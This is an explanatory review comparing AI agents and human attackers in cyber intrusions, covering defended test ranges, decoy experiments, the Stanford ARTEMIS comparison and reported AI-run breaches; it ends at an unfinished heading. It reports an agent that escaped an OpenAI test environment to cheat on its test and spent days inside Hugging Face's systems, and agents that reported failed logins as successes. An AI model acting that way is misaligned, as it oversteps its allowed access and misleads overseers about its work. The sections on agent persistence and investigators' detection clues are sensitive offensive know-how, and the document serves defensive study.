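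Early detection did not guarantee a good outcome for the defender. One defender noticed an attacker after 8 minutes, but the attacker still took all 12 machines in reach, including the defender's own. Another attacker took over the whole domain in 84 minutes without being noticed. In the military network, attackers failed whether the defender spotted them early, late or not at all. The researchers conclude that the network's layout decided who won and that changing passwords beforehand mattered more than watching for intruders. But they tested only two networks, so they can't separate the effect of the layout from the networks' other differences.

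In one run, the defender evicted the attacker from a mail server, the kind of event needed to test maintained access. But the study's outcome measure counts compromised machines without separating those the attacker still held at the end from those it had lost.

Some designers make the defender's skill adjustable. *ZERO-APT* (2026) describes a test with an AI defender at three levels. At the lowest level, the defender has no detection rules and must find the attack among records of normal activity. The middle level adds four rules and removes the normal activity, and the highest also gives the defender information about the attacker's methods. Fixed levels make it easier to compare attackers. The middle level is meant to resemble an ordinary company's security team, but a real team's logs also contain normal activity.

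### A security product that changed during the test

Many real companies use commercial EDR, which is harder to hold constant than a defender built for an experiment. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) tested two AI agents that chose settings for Microsoft Defender XDR. Over nine days, they ran 20 attacks on a network of eight machines using NodeZero, an automated testing product made by their employer, Horizon3.ai. Since the agents were defenders, the study doesn't show how long an attacking agent could stay in a network, but it shows how reliable EDR would be for measuring that.

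The product's behaviour changed between two baseline attacks, on 18 and 20 May, even though the network and settings were the same. It automatically blocked a user account's activity 111 times in the first attack and 991 times in the second. It also began to record kinds of blocking that had not appeared in the earlier logs.

One reason for such changes is that the product takes earlier activity into account. In early trials, alerts left over from previous attacks raised the machines' risk ratings, and the product then cut off the next attacks so early that several tests in a row produced almost no data. Prinos and Brush then cleared old alerts and reset the ratings between runs. This lowered the baselines, but the product's behavior remained inconsistent. In one later trial, the count rose from 71 to 924, even though the defending agent's only choice had been to leave a protection switched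 off.

This is a serious problem for tests of attackers. If one agent had attacked on 18 May and another on 20 May, the second might have met nine times as much blocking and looked much clumsier, even if the two were equally good. Alternating the agents on the same day would reduce the problem, as would repeating a fixed attack at intervals to measure how much the product had changed. Prinos and Brush warn that a single baseline may no longer be representative a few attacks later. Nobody outside the vendor can rerun an old test against the product as it was then.

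Clearing a detection product's history before every test run also has a drawback, because it removes one of the things that probably make a long stay difficult. An intruder who stays for weeks sets off a series of small alerts, and a product that counts each one as further evidence of an intrusion may eventually act.

The logs are also unreliable for timing detections. For certain rules, the product reports each program at most once an hour. The blocks that these rules recorded typically appeared 8 to 24 minutes from the matching attack step. CrowdStrike's average breakout time is 29 minutes, so an error of that size could put an alert before or after the lateral movement it was supposed to stop. One of the two rules the agents used most fired mainly on ordinary Windows activity, so a tester who counted its alerts as detections would mostly have been timing false alarms.

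It is equally hard to tell whether the defending agents or the product's own automation stopped an attack. Across the 16 attacks after the baselines, rules chosen by the agents accounted for 51 recorded blocks and the automation for 4,707. The hourly limit hides some of the agents' blocks, so their true share is higher than the recorded 1%, but crediting them with every block would greatly overstate their contribution.

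### RAND's novices and the agents that followed them

Studies of whether AI lets unskilled people carry out attacks also lack a defender. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, commissioned by AISI, in which a randomly chosen half of the 157 participants had access to AI models from 2025. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, and they attempted three multi-stage attacks.

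On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the differences were too small to rule out chance. AI helped most on the first questions, and the researchers suggest that this help gave novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue. The models also refused requests from half of the participants who had AI access.

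RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, while participants had been given up to eight hours. Solving all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

RAND concludes that anyone who can install the software can now carry out such attacks. This is plausible, but RAND did not bring the novices back to test it. The second study also used newer models and had them act on their own instead of advising a person, so it can't show which change made the difference.

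In one case, an agent found what a different model had achieved in an earlier attempt and built on it, saving time and money. In a real network, access can similarly outlast the intruder who gained it, and an incomplete clean-up could give the next agent a head start. When this happens in a test, the second agent's score partly reflects the first agent's work. Testers can avoid this by restoring the network completely between attempts, but then they can't observe how an agent uses what another has left behind.

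RAND calls for tests with active defenders because the agents solved these challenges so easily. It also points out that AI may be helping defenders, an effect that tests without defenders will miss. Tests with defenders would cost more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

### Hours instead of weeks

Adding a defender lets testers observe outcomes that cannot occur on an undefended range, such as an attacker slowed to a third of its former speed, a foothold restored after antivirus software removed it, or an intruder shut out for six hours. Noisy activity also has consequences, because a defender can detect it and respond. However, none of the studies above reports how often agents regained access after a defender removed them, which would be the most informative measure of maintained access.

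The alert levels in these tests are artificial. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of real security teams that faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, came from true attacks. A defending agent in a simulated network has few or no employees to confuse with the attacker, and with a half-hour head start it already knows that an attack is coming. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that this is a best case for the defender. The tests don't show whether an attacker that set off thousands of alerts in such a network would also stand out at a large company or go unnoticed among the other alerts.

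The runs are also very short. The longest defended run lasted about 12 hours, less than 4% of the 14-day median dwell time in Mandiant's cases. Balassone and colleagues argue that longer sessions would not have changed their results, because each contest was settled within two or three hours or had reached a stalemate. That argument is reasonable for who wins but doesn't hold for dwell time, because an attacker that has taken over a network can still be discovered the next day.

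Longer runs may create new problems for agents. In sessions of more than eight hours, the software in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* had to condense the attacking agent's record, and the agent lost passwords and findings and rescanned machines it had already examined. Repeated scanning gives a defender more chances to notice. Nobody has published a defended run lasting several weeks, so it is unknown whether these problems would end an intrusion of that length. In the company network, three attackers had gone undetected for about five and a half hours when the researchers ended the test.

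## What people and agents do after a failed attempt

The most detailed records of what attackers do after a failure come from experiments in which professional hackers attacked simulated networks while researchers logged their keystrokes. Most of these experiments tested ways to waste an intruder's time, so the researchers planted obstacles that nobody could overcome. The records are therefore more useful for studying when people give up than how often trying again succeeds.

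### Professional hackers and decoy machines

*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes the largest experiment. More than 130 professional red-teamers took part over two days. Each had a separate copy of a network with 50 real machines, and some copies also had 50 decoys. The decoys responded to scans much as real machines would, but every attempt to break into them or log in failed. The researchers warned some participants that there might be deception on the network. They recorded keystrokes, network traffic, screens and heart rates, and asked participants to report their findings in a chat program as they worked.

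Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed a day's work by 123 of the participants. Among other things, they searched the screen recordings for messages saying that one well-known method of breaking in had failed:

| Group | People with failure messages | Failure messages | Average for those people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
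| No decoys, no warning | 19 of 34 | 1,121 | 59 |
| No decoys, warning | 12 of 28 | 1,092 | 91 |
| Decoys, no warning | 16 of 29 | 3,015 | 188 |
| Decoys, warning | 16 of 29 | 1,098 | 69 |

The researchers think that people who met decoys without a warning kept retrying because they blamed themselves or their tools. People in an earlier pilot study gave the same explanation. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and one person stuck in a loop could have produced the roughly 1,900 extra messages. A single attempt may also produce several messages.

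The login records are stronger evidence. Each decoy group had roughly 30 people. In the unwarned group, 22 tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 11 in the warned group, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The unwarned group also set off about four times as many login alerts. Yet the warned group aimed the most popular attack tool at an average of 3.4 decoys, compared with 1.7 for the unwarned group. The warned participants seem to have tried more machines and spent less effort on each. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that they may also have been quicker to give up altogether, but say this needs more research.

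Some retrying is sensible, because an attack on a real machine can fail for a temporary reason such as a typing error. Suppose an attacker is 90% sure that a machine is vulnerable, and an attack on a vulnerable machine works half the time. The attacker should be only 53% sure after three failures in a row, 22% sure after five, and less than 1% sure after ten. The attacker can learn that a machine is a decoy only by failing several times.

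Self-reports are a poor substitute for logs of what people did. The group given both decoys and a warning made the least progress, but only 24% of its members wrote end-of-day reports that focused mainly on failure, compared with 27% in the group given neither, which made the most progress. The researchers suggest that the warning gave people an excuse for failing. One participant, whose network had no decoys, complained of spending most of the day on false trails laid by the defenders.

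The experiment was also short. More than half the participants said their usual jobs last a week or more, so with more time, someone who gave up on a machine might have returned to it the next day with a better idea.

### Lures and sunk costs

*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes data from GAMBiT, a later project that gave people more time. Participants spent two eight-hour days trying to steal files from a simulated business with about 40 machines. The researchers recorded their keystrokes, commands and network traffic, and asked them every hour what they were attempting and, in later rounds, why.

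*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 61 people in three rounds. In two of the rounds, the network contained lures meant to exploit common errors of judgement. One lure, a password-protected file that led nowhere, was meant to exploit the sunk cost fallacy, which is carrying on with something because of what one has already put into it. In the first round, 18 of 19 people came across the file and 10 of them worked on it.

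Together, the lures appear to have worked. People on the network without lures aimed 67.8% of their commands at the 13 machines on the route to the data, compared with 49.5% for the later of the two groups with lures. Those without lures also got further, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and most people in the experiment never got past the second of 12 stages. The groups took part at different times, so the lures may not be the only difference between them.

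One lure was an ordinary command that the researchers had altered to close the attacker's session, a small test of how people respond to being thrown out. They found no clear increase in the number of times people logged back in, and they could not separate this lure's effect from those of the other lures on the same machine.

GAMBiT also tried to define irrational persistence mathematically. In its model, an attacker keeps working on a machine as long as

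expected reward ≥ −λ × sunk cost

where λ is the strength of the bias. For example, suppose an attacker has spent four hours on a locked file. Opening it would take three more hours and has a 20% chance of saving ten hours elsewhere. The expected reward is 0.2 × 10 − 3, or −1 hour. An attacker with no bias (λ = 0) stops, while one with λ = 0.5 tolerates an expected loss of up to two hours and carries on.

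However, an attacker who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain an hour, so carrying on is rational. The log looks the same whether the attacker is stubborn or optimistic. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to know what the attacker believed, but the model relies partly on experts' guesses about what each action is worth and how risky it is.

Other scores in the project conflict. Dropping an action after it fails raises an attacker's score for "base rate neglect", here meaning overreaction to the latest result. Repeating an action that works less often than experts expect raises the score for confirmation bias. An attacker whose action keeps failing therefore looks biased whether they repeat it or drop it. Beltz and colleagues designed but never implemented the measure closest to perseverance, "cognitive flexibility", which would have tracked when people abandoned a failing approach,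 changed tools or tried another route.

Smaller studies have used simpler measures. *Evidence of Cognitive Biases in Cyber Attackers from An Empirical Study* treats repeatedly targeting the same system despite earlier failures as a sign of the sunk cost fallacy. In *Discovering Cognitive Biases in Cyber Attackers' Network Exploitation Activities*, Aggarwal, Venkatesan and colleagues (2024) watched six people from a cybersecurity company. Participants caught by the simulated defences went back a step and had to choose a different machine, password or method, so the study can't show whether they would have changed their approach without this rule. About 77% of the time, participants chose an easy, unreliable script over a reliable tool that took more effort.

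Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues, in *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers*, had 33 skilled attackers work both with and without fake target files, which sat on a server running suspiciously old software. The attackers performed significantly worse with the fake files. Since everyone worked under both conditions, differences in skill between groups can't explain the result. GrammaTech's *The Cyberpsychology of Hackers* reports that attackers in the company's experiments overwhelmingly stayed on the machine they were already attacking, whether or not the researchers had tried to influence them. If that is typical, the human baseline rate of switching machines would be low.

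### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2026), Lin, Jones and colleagues had people and agents attack the same live network, which belonged to Stanford's computer science department and had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. Ten professionals each received $2,000 and could work actively for up to ten hours over at most four days.

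The researchers also tested six existing agents and one of their own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other models that can work in parallel, and a separate component checks each finding before it is submitted. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

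Each weakness that a participant reported earned points for technical complexity and for severity:

total score = sum over findings of (technical complexity + severity)

Severity ranged from 1 point for an informative finding to 8 for a critical one. Points for technical complexity depended on how hard the weakness was to detect (D) and to exploit (E). Participants got D + E if they exploited the weakness and D − 0.2E if they only confirmed it. For example, a critical weakness with D = 4 and E = 5 would earn 8 + 4 + 5 = 17 points if exploited and 8 + 4 − 1 = 11 if only confirmed. Oddly, among weaknesses that are only confirmed, those that are harder to exploit earn less.

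| Participant | Valid findings | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS placed second overall and the GPT-5 version seventh. Three of the existing agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo, which had done well on MHBench, stalled while exploring the network.

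The ranking might change if the study were repeated. Lin and colleagues say their samples were too small for meaningful statistical tests, and the top professional had studied the public side of the network before the timed test began. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked, so no participant had to recover from being blocked.

The press could easily misread the cost figures in the paper's abstract, which compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. The $18 version placed seventh, while the version that placed second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional.

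People and agents also followed up discoveries differently. When a scan found something promising, ARTEMIS immediately assigned another model to investigate it. People could follow only one lead at a time, and the second-ranked professional noted a vulnerable server but never went back to it. But the best professionals were more likely to use a weakness to get further in, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. On one remote-control system, eight of the ten professionals found a flaw that let an attacker run commands on Windows machines. ARTEMIS missed that flaw and reported a minor misconfiguration.

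The opposite happened with an older server, whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not open its login page. The professionals gave up, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line. This is a good example of people abandoning a workable route, but weaker evidence that the agent persevered. ARTEMIS was poor at using graphical programs and worked from the command line anyway, so it may never have faced the obstacle that stopped the people.

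### How the agents failed

Lin and colleagues then looked more closely at four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They sent the GPT-5 version after each one again, with five levels of hints and up to two hours per attempt. The 20 attempts ended in three ways:

- In eight, ARTEMIS found the weakness.
- In eight, it reported something else and missed the weakness.
- In four, it ran out of time without reporting anything.

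ARTEMIS therefore reported some other problem in two thirds of the failures. The researchers think it probably moved on once it had found something on a machine. They conclude that it had the technical skill to exploit these weaknesses but had trouble recognising them. That is plausible, since it found each of the four at least once, but it had only one attempt for each weakness and hint level. The results are also erratic. According to the paper's table, ARTEMIS found the remote-control flaw with a medium hint and with only the machine's address, but missed it with the most detailed hint. The paper's text instead says it succeeded with medium and high hints.

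Giving up early was a more basic failure. Codex declared itself finished in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the professionals kept submitting findings throughout their allotted time. One version of ARTEMIS worked for 16 hours using the same model as Codex, GPT-5, so the model alone can't explain why Codex stopped so early. Much of ARTEMIS's persistence came from the software around the model, which keeps a task list and notes, and divides long jobs into sessions that each start from a summary of the last.

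Agents also sometimes failed without noticing, which left them no reason to try anything else. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in to some systems with default passwords when the servers had rejected it and sent it back to the login page. The servers' replies carried a code that normally means success, but a person looking at the page would have seen the login form again. Across both versions, 7 of ARTEMIS's 22 submissions (32%) were invalid, though not all seven were mistaken logins. The professionals had 2 invalid submissions out of 71 (about 3%).

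All these agents used models from 2025, and newer models have overcome some of the problems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted more than 15 hours, so early stopping no longer limits the best agents. AISI also describes the Astra models testing and revising hypotheses, which suggests that they recover better, though AISI doesn't report how often.

Other problems persisted at least into the models of early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 lost passwords and repeated scans in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, and the agents in *AgentCyberRange* lingered on machines with no weakness, much as the Tularosa participants did on decoys. Neither study counted these failures, so it is unclear whether they have become rarer with newer models.

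### What counts as a recovery

Even with a complete log, researchers have to decide what counts as a failure and what counts as recovery. Suppose two intruders want the payroll records, and both fail to get into the file server at 10:00. The first intruder repeats the same attack twice, switches to a second approach at 10:30, and gets in with a third at 11:30. The second intruder leaves the file server at 10:01 and finds a backup copy of the records on another machine at 10:20.

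The first intruder made three attempts before switching and took 90 minutes to recover. The second made one attempt and never got into the file server. Whether the second intruder recovered depends on how the failure is defined. If it is defined as not getting the payroll records, both intruders recovered, and the second was more than four times as fast. The second gave up, and only the first recovered, if the failure is defined as not entering the file server. ARTEMIS's habit of moving on could similarly count as giving up or as a sensible change of target, depending on whether it later found something better.

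Average time to recover excludes failures that an attacker never recovers from, just as breakout time excludes intruders who never break out. An intruder who overcomes one easy obstacle in five minutes and gives up on nine others has an average of only five minutes. The share of failures recovered would account for the other nine, but it depends on the obstacles. On a network full of decoys, even a perfect attacker would have a low share, because the best response to most failures would be to leave.

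The studies covered so far have applied these measures unevenly:

| Measure | People | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts before switching | Indirectly, through failure messages and decoy logins in Tularosa | Not reported |
| Time to recover | Not reported | Some quickly restored footholds in *AgentCyberRange*, without times |
| Share of failures recovered | Not reported | Not reported for attacks on networks |
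| Findings over time | Stanford comparison | Stanford comparison |
| Share of findings that were valid | Stanford comparison | Stanford comparison |

The only two measures applied to both people and agents describe what they found, not how they responded to failure. In the Stanford study, a participant who found nothing for three hours might have been trying one failed approach after another, waiting for a scan to finish, or taking a break. The researchers measured the share of time participants spent typing, but it did not correlate with success.

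Better data on people already exist. Beltz and colleagues have released the GAMBiT participants' keystrokes and command histories with their timings, so other researchers could count how often people repeated a failed action and measure how long they took to change course. As with dwell time, a fair comparison with agents would require them to attack the same network.

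## Reports of real intrusions run by AI agents

Since November 2025, several companies have described break-ins at real organisations in which AI agents did much of the work. Nobody had simplified these networks for a test, and the defenders had no warning that an agent would attack. But the companies wrote to alert other defenders, so they rarely give the times, failures and recoveries needed for a comparison with human intruders.

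### The GTG-1002 campaign

The earliest detailed account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and says is sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed the group using the company's agent software, Claude Code, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

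People chose the targets. The group's own software then split each attack into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. People stepped in at a few points, to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords inside the network, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic gives two examples of how long each side worked:

| Stage | Claude | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
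| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Taking data from a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10% to 20% of the total effort. In the two examples, people account for about 3% to 5% of the time, if short human times are paired with short Claude times and long with long. This can still be consistent with Anthropic's estimate, because the examples leave out choosing targets and building the software. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but doesn't explain how it turned these into a percentage.

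A percentage of this kind is also a poor measure of how much the operation depended on people. If a person makes five decisions and an agent issues 995 commands, the agent has taken 99.5% of the actions, but it might have achieved nothing without those decisions.

Claude moved laterally by trying stolen passwords on internal systems and working out which systems each password opened. Anthropic gives no breakout time. Any such time would include the minutes or hours before an operator looked at the results and gave permission, so it would depend on how quickly the operator responded as well as on the agent's speed.

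To maintain access in the database example, Claude created a backdoor account. Anthropic also found evidence that the group later handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, which stopped the intruders from using Claude but didn't close any backdoors in the victims' networks. Dwell time is therefore hard to define, and Anthropic doesn't say when each victim discovered the intrusion or how long anyone stayed inside.

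Anthropic also uses "persistent" to describe the stored notes that let Claude resume work after a break, in sessions spread over several days. These notes don't preserve access to the victim's network.

The report has little on recovery from failure, but it describes a problem that makes recovery less likely. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, and people had to check its results. ARTEMIS had the same problem with its mistaken logins at Stanford.

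Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, written soon after the campaign became public, lists error recovery among the main weaknesses of models at the time. The models could sometimes get out of simple dead ends, but had trouble choosing another route when one was blocked. The later Zero Energy results show that this assessment is out of date for the best models.

### Three days in a cloud network

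Later reports describe much shorter operations. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Attack Breaches AWS Cloud in Under 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that on 28 November 2025, attackers using language models gained full administrative control of an Amazon cloud environment in under ten minutes. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* reports that they also moved through 19 identities. That is a lot of lateral movement, but most of it may have happened before or after they gained administrative control, which is where the ten-minute measurement ends.

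In July 2026, the Israeli security company Sygnia described a lone attacker who took 72 hours to compromise an organisation's Amazon cloud systems. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* that AI helped the attacker simultaneously search for passwords, set up ways to return, copy data, and disrupt services to show the victim what the attacker could do. The attacker successfully extorted the victim, according to OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours*.

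The attacker maintained access by creating new users and access keys, opening remote connections and changing the files that the organisation used to deploy its software. Elektrine's *Sygnia*, an unsigned summary of the company's report, adds that each newly stolen password led to another round of searching and spreading. This describes lateral movement well and shows the attacker building on successes, but neither account describes a failed attempt or what the attacker did once the victim started removing the new users and keys.

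Seventy-two hours is also not especially fast. In the fastest quarter of Unit 42's cases from the previous year, intruders were stealing data within 72 minutes. Sygnia was impressed by how much one person did in three days. Muncaster notes that the victim's gaps in monitoring and preparation helped the attacker, so the same person might have done less elsewhere.

### An agent that left its test

In another intrusion that July, an AI agent escaped from a test environment where OpenAI was measuring its hacking ability with its safety filters off. Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, says the agent took over a stranger's machine and from there spent two and a half days inside the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agent took 17,600 recorded actions with nobody directing it.

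This case is the best evidence that an agent can keep a real intrusion going by itself for days, because in all the others a person could have helped the agent when it got stuck, and here nobody did. The agent reached the company's internal network and set up its own channels for controlling machines, so it moved laterally and kept a connection. OpenAI and Hugging Face each published a detailed account of their side, and Hugging Face's includes commands and timestamps. A researcher could search such a record for failures and see what the agent did after each one, although Akamai doesn't give counts of either.

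The agent was looking for a way to cheat on its test, so the two and a half days don't show how long it could have stayed if told to remain hidden for as long as possible.

### Ten hours and "two weeks"

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (September 2026) describes an extortionist whose agents moved through a company's network in under ten hours. The agents found passwords in the company's code, used them to reach the administrators' credentials, and then moved on to its cloud and AI services.

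The agents set up five kinds of lasting access at once, using login keys, cloud functions, restart settings, cloud identities and the systems that build the company's software. If the defenders had removed one, the others could still have let the intruder back in. None of the other reports describes such thorough preparation. But Unit 42 doesn't say what happened when the company tried to clean up, so the case shows only that the agents prepared for some of their access to be removed. Unit 42 suggests that agents could also maintain and test all these routes in parallel, which is plausible, but it doesn't report seeing this.

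One attempt did fail. The attacker tried to plant backdoors in files that configure the company's cloud systems, but the company's rules for approving changes blocked them. Unit 42 doesn't say what the agents tried next.

In *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day*, a close reading of the report, Cornelißen (2026) points out that the report's diagram has a person at the top who sets goals, judges which routes have worked and resumes blocked tasks. Below this person, one agent used each failed request as feedback for its next attempt. Because the person decided whether to return to a stalled task, crediting all the persistence to the agent would overstate what it could do alone.

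Much of the press coverage repeated Unit 42's estimate that people would have needed around two weeks. The estimate does not come from timing anyone on that network, and the speed-up it implies depends on what "two weeks" means:

- Ten working days of eight hours make 80 hours, so the agents were at least 8 times as fast.
- Fourteen days around the clock make 336 hours, or about 34 times the agents' ten.
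- If a team of five needed ten working days, it would put in 400 hours of labour, or 40 times as much.

Unit 42's two-week estimate is probably for more than one person, since Unit 42 likens the attack to a coordinated effort by several red teams. Sygnia's estimate of "several weeks" is for one person working alone, according to ThaiCERT's *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026). The two estimates therefore can't show which attacker gained more from AI. Unit 42's estimate also matches Mandiant's 14-day median dwell time only by coincidence, since dwell time includes days when the intruder does nothing.

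### Frameworks that attackers can reuse

By autumn, investigators were describing groups of cases. In September, according to SecurityBrief Asia, Google's analysts reported that attackers had taken over a cloud resource, then planned, built and launched a mass password theft in less than six hours. That time includes preparation, so it doesn't show how long the attackers spent in any victim's network.

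The same analysts saw attackers testing groups of agents that could handle operational errors. According to CyberInsider, the analysts drew on Mandiant's investigations, Google's tracking of attackers, and activity on Google's own platforms. This evidence is broader than that from one company's break-in, but neither account gives the number of errors the agents met or overcame.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with Mandiant and published on 30 October, advises defenders on intrusions run with ARTEX and similar frameworks, the software around a model that lets it act as an agent. These frameworks are for penetration testing, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked to find weaknesses. Two weeks later, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) reported breaches carried out with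 Cairn, an open-source framework.

GTG-1002 built its own framework, but attackers can now use a ready-made one. Researchers can also use open-source frameworks for measurement, by running the same software on a simulated network and recording every step. Victims usually can't record a real intrusion that completely.

The closest thing to a data set is *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), which covers more than ten campaigns tracked for Unit 42 between July and September 2026. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each began with a web shell on a vulnerable web application. A person supplied this foothold and set the goal, and the agent then took over. Like the tests on AISI's ranges, the campaigns are therefore evidence about what agents do once they have a foothold.

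In one campaign, the agent used stolen passwords to move from a Linux server to a Windows server. Within two minutes it began installing web shells there, and over the next 26 minutes it put them in more than 40 places. This was a very thorough but conspicuous way to secure access. The two minutes seem to start when the agent reached the Windows server, so they are not a breakout time.

The review also has the clearest examples of perseverance in a criminal case. One agent tried five ways of gaining greater control of a machine, switching methods as earlier attempts failed. Another was blocked when it tried to steal cloud credentials, switched to a different method and succeeded. Both changed their approach rather than just retrying. However, Faisal doesn't say whether the first agent's fifth attempt worked, so we can't tell whether it recovered.

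It is also unclear how much help the agents had. The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals* reports that the agents adjusted and retried without waiting for instructions, but that attackers edited the prompts as they went and people still drove most of the attacks. In some campaigns, a person told the agent to establish persistence (a way back in), so the agent did not always do this on its own initiative.

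### Commands per second

In one of the campaigns, the agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 different commands. That is 8,400 seconds divided by 800, or one command every 10.5 seconds. Another campaign lasted 12 days and had more than 8,000 commands. Dividing by active time, when the agent was working, gives a very different rate from dividing by elapsed time, which includes the pauses:

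| Intrusion | Recorded | Time | Average gap | Account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-day campaign | About 800 commands | 140 minutes, active | 10.5 seconds | Faisal |
| Two-day campaign | About 800 commands | Up to 48 hours, elapsed | Up to 3.6 minutes | Faisal |
| 12-day campaign | Over 8,000 commands | 12 days, elapsed | About 2.2 minutes or less | Faisal |
| Hugging Face | 17,600 actions | 2.5 days, elapsed | 12.3 seconds | Akamai |

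If the agent in the 12-day campaign worked as fast as the one in the two-day campaign, its 8,000 commands took a little over 23 hours of active time, an average of less than two hours a day. Elapsed time is the right measure to compare with human dwell times, while active time is closer to the hours that testers record on a cyber range.

The Hugging Face agent is the exception, as it appears to have taken few long breaks. Its average gap over the whole two and a half days is almost as short as the other agent's average while active. It had no operator who needed sleep or had to approve the next step. But an "action" in one record may not be the same as a "command" in another, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

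Unit 42 also found that the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a person was in control and 1.4 seconds once the agent took over, about 17 times shorter. The Jerusalem Post combines these figures incorrectly, saying that 800 commands in 140 minutes is one every 1.4 seconds, a rate that would have produced 6,000 commands.

The median and the average can both be right. If nine gaps last 1.4 seconds each and the tenth lasts 92.4 seconds, perhaps because the agent is waiting for a long search to finish, the median is 1.4 seconds and the average is 10.5. The real figures may differ for other reasons too. The medians may not come from the two-day campaign, and 800 is the number of different commands, so if the agent ran any of them more than once, its average gap was shorter than 10.5 seconds.

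The comparison between 23.9 and 1.4 seconds benefits from people and agents having worked in the same campaigns, but they probably did different jobs. A person deciding what to attack enters fewer commands than an agent listing everything on a server. A single command can also start a script that does the work of a hundred, so an intruder who enters fewer commands isn't necessarily slower.

### How investigators recognise an agent

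Investigators usually see the commands that reached a victim's machines but not the model that wrote them, so they have to infer that an agent was involved. Some of their clues are much more reliable than others.

Anthropic had the best view of the attackers' activity because their requests went through its service. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was running the agent. Unit 42 once had a similar view by luck, when an agent started a file server in its home directory and exposed the attackers' tools and some of their targets.

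The evidence that the attacker in the ten-hour breach used AI is much stronger than the evidence about which models were used. Unit 42 reports calls to several models in parallel, structured notes passed between agents, and scripts that it believes with high confidence were written by AI. During negotiations, the attacker told the victim's side that the attack had used frontier AI models. Cornelißen objects that this is only the word of an extortionist, who gains from sounding formidable. The objection is fair about the choice of models, since Unit 42 names none.

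Other clues come from the scripts. Faisal reports that the agents in Unit 42's review used section headings in every campaign and left notes of their reasoning in more than half. Hackread describes a script in the Amazon case from November 2025 that tried to reach made-up account numbers such as 123456789012, a mistake typical of AI. These clues are good evidence that a model wrote the scripts, but weaker evidence that an agent ran them, because a person can ask a chatbot for a script and run it unedited.

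Speed has the same weakness, because ordinary automated software can also act within seconds, as the 22-second hand-offs between criminal groups showed. A better sign is a quick sequence in which each command depends on the result of the previous one, since an ordinary script can adapt only in ways its programmer foresaw.

Treating speed as evidence of AI also makes some of the conclusions circular. According to Elektrine, Sygnia took the short timeline as one sign that the attacker had used AI, then credited AI with shortening the timeline. If Unit 42 similarly used fast typing to decide when an agent was in control, the agent's median gap was certain to be short. The headings found in "every" campaign raise the same doubt, because investigators might not have recognised an agent that left none.

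### Which cases come to light

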